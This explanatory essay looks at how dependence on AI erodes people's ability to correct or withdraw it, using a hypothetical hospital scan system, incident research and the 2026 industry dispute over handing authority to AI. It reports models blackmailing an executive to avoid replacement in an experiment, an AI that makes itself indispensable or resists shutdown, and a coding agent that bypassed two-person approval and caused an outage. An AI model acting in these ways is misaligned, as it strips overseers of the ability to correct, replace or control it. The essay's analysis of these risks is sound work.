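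Suppose the hospitals' supplier discovers that its system misses one kind of tumour. The repair will take as long as a long outage, and each hospital will lose 20 units if the system keeps running during the repair. When all ten had fallback staff, switching it off might have cost them 4 units each in overtime, so they would have done it. Now each would lose 55 units by switching it off, so they leave it running. By this point that is the better choice for their patients, even though the AI has done nothing to resist being switched off.

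People who work on AI safety worry about this dependence because developers may discover faults in a model, including unintended goals, only after it is in wide use. To correct the model, they may have to withdraw it for a while. The more heavily people depend on it, the worse the fault has to be before anyone withdraws it.

The developers may be in this position themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. That figure doesn't measure how well Anthropic's engineers would cope without Claude, but they might well want Claude's help to repair Claude itself.

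Anthropic can evidently still slow its AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. But withdrawing a model that hospitals depend on would be much harder than delaying one that nobody uses yet.

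### An AI that makes itself indispensable

An AI system could also make itself hard to replace in order to pursue some other goal. Staying in use would help with almost any goal, because a system will usually achieve less of its goal once people switch it off. Open resistance to being switched off would alarm people, but a system that was extremely useful and wrote code only it could understand might just seem to be doing a good job.

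Some evidence suggests that models will act to avoid being replaced. In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which 16 leading models managed email at invented companies. In one experiment, the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so in most of theirs. However, the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and newer models may behave differently. The experiment also didn't test whether models would slowly make a company dependent on them, which is very different from threatening someone in a single episode.

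Models flatter users and try to prolong conversations, and both may make people more dependent. But this isn't good evidence of a plan to stay in use, because training on what users like would produce the same behaviour in a model with no such goal.

A better test would be to give a model a long programming project and tell it, in half of the runs, that another model would take over next month. Outside programmers who didn't know which runs were which would then try to maintain the code. It would be worrying if they found the code harder to work with when the model had been told it would be replaced, because good programmers make their code clearer when they expect to hand over a project.

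An AI system, such as one trained on Heitzig and Potham's objective, might resist being switched off to protect the people who depend on it.

### Why people stop supervising

People can correct a system only if somebody is watching it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (November 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues examined 695 reported incidents in which something went wrong between an AI agent and the people using or encountering it. They took the incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 types of failure, counting some incidents under several types. They defined agents broadly, including companion chatbots and driver-assistance systems.

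Of the 695 incidents, 54 involved unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency. In 49 of these, the system had little autonomy, meaning the user took part at every step. Most of the 49 involved people who relied on a chatbot for comfort or advice, such as a 14-year-old boy who became intensely attached to a Character.AI companion and died by suicide. In the other five, people relied on the judgement and actions of a more autonomous system.

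Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a Tesla driver who died in 2016 when his car drove under a lorry crossing the highway. He had used Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes of his last trip, and in that time his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

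Each uneventful trip probably made supervision seem less necessary, but a run of good trips is weak evidence about rare failures. If a system fails on one trip in 1,000, a driver has an 82% chance of seeing no failure in his first 200 trips. If it fails on one in a million, he will almost certainly see none. Most drivers would have the same experience with both systems, though only the second is anywhere near safe enough to use unsupervised.

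Office workers can slip into the same habit. Suppose an employee has to approve each action of a coding agent, which makes one mistake in 1,000 actions. If each check takes three minutes, she spends an average of 50 hours checking for each mistake she catches. It would make sense to stop checking if a typical mistake took an hour to fix, but not if a mistake could delete the customer database. She can't tell from the 999 good actions how serious the next mistake will be.

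Requiring a second person's approval doesn't always help. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was working on a bug and bypassed the usual two-person approval because it had inherited an engineer's access. It took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

A collection of incidents like this can show that a kind of failure happens and how, but not how common it is. Wang and colleagues say so and draw no conclusions from the size of their counts. The 49 and the 5 don't show that chatbots make people more dependent than autonomous agents do, because low-autonomy systems account for 453 of the 695 incidents, and most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so people have had less time to form habits around those systems. Journalists will also report a teenager's death but not a hospital whose staff quietly lose the ability to read scans themselves. Even if they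 did, Wang and colleagues would have left the hospital out until something went wrong, because they included only actual failures and harms.

Their search also missed some relevant incidents. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that it missed about 230 in all. All 23 fit the existing types of failure, so the list of types is more reliable than the counts.

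Their practical advice is to give people controls between delegating everything to an AI and switching it off entirely. When the design tool Figma kept producing copies of Apple's Weather app, for example, the company disabled the whole feature. If the hospitals could withhold from their AI only the scans where it misses tumours, and send those few to their remaining radiologists, correcting it would cost each hospital far less than 55 units.

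### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Citing unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some of the company's employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing disease or preventing disasters, refusing to give it authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the cars are safer than human drivers.

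Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people will really want to hand control to AI where lives and safety are at stake. Amodei has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He thinks AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern society, which he distinguishes from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

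His rivals presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". He and his colleague Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, had told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will take over running society. He explains in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that people hold this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good.

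Amodei replied that some rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). He has a point, because all of these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. Castro suggests that the leaders may disagree less in practice than in their rhetoric.

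Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the hospitals' case. They gave the AI a single task and no governing role, yet after eight years they depended on it too much to switch it off. OpenAI's proposed limit wouldn't have helped them either, because reading scans doesn't require superintelligence.

The argument from self-driving cars is a strong one for letting AI do tasks it does better than people. If AI reads scans better than radiologists, patients will die when a hospital refuses to use it. But letting an AI do a task is a separate decision from giving up the ability to take the task back. The hospitals could have let the AI read every scan and still kept their radiologists in practice, at a cost of 3 units a year each.
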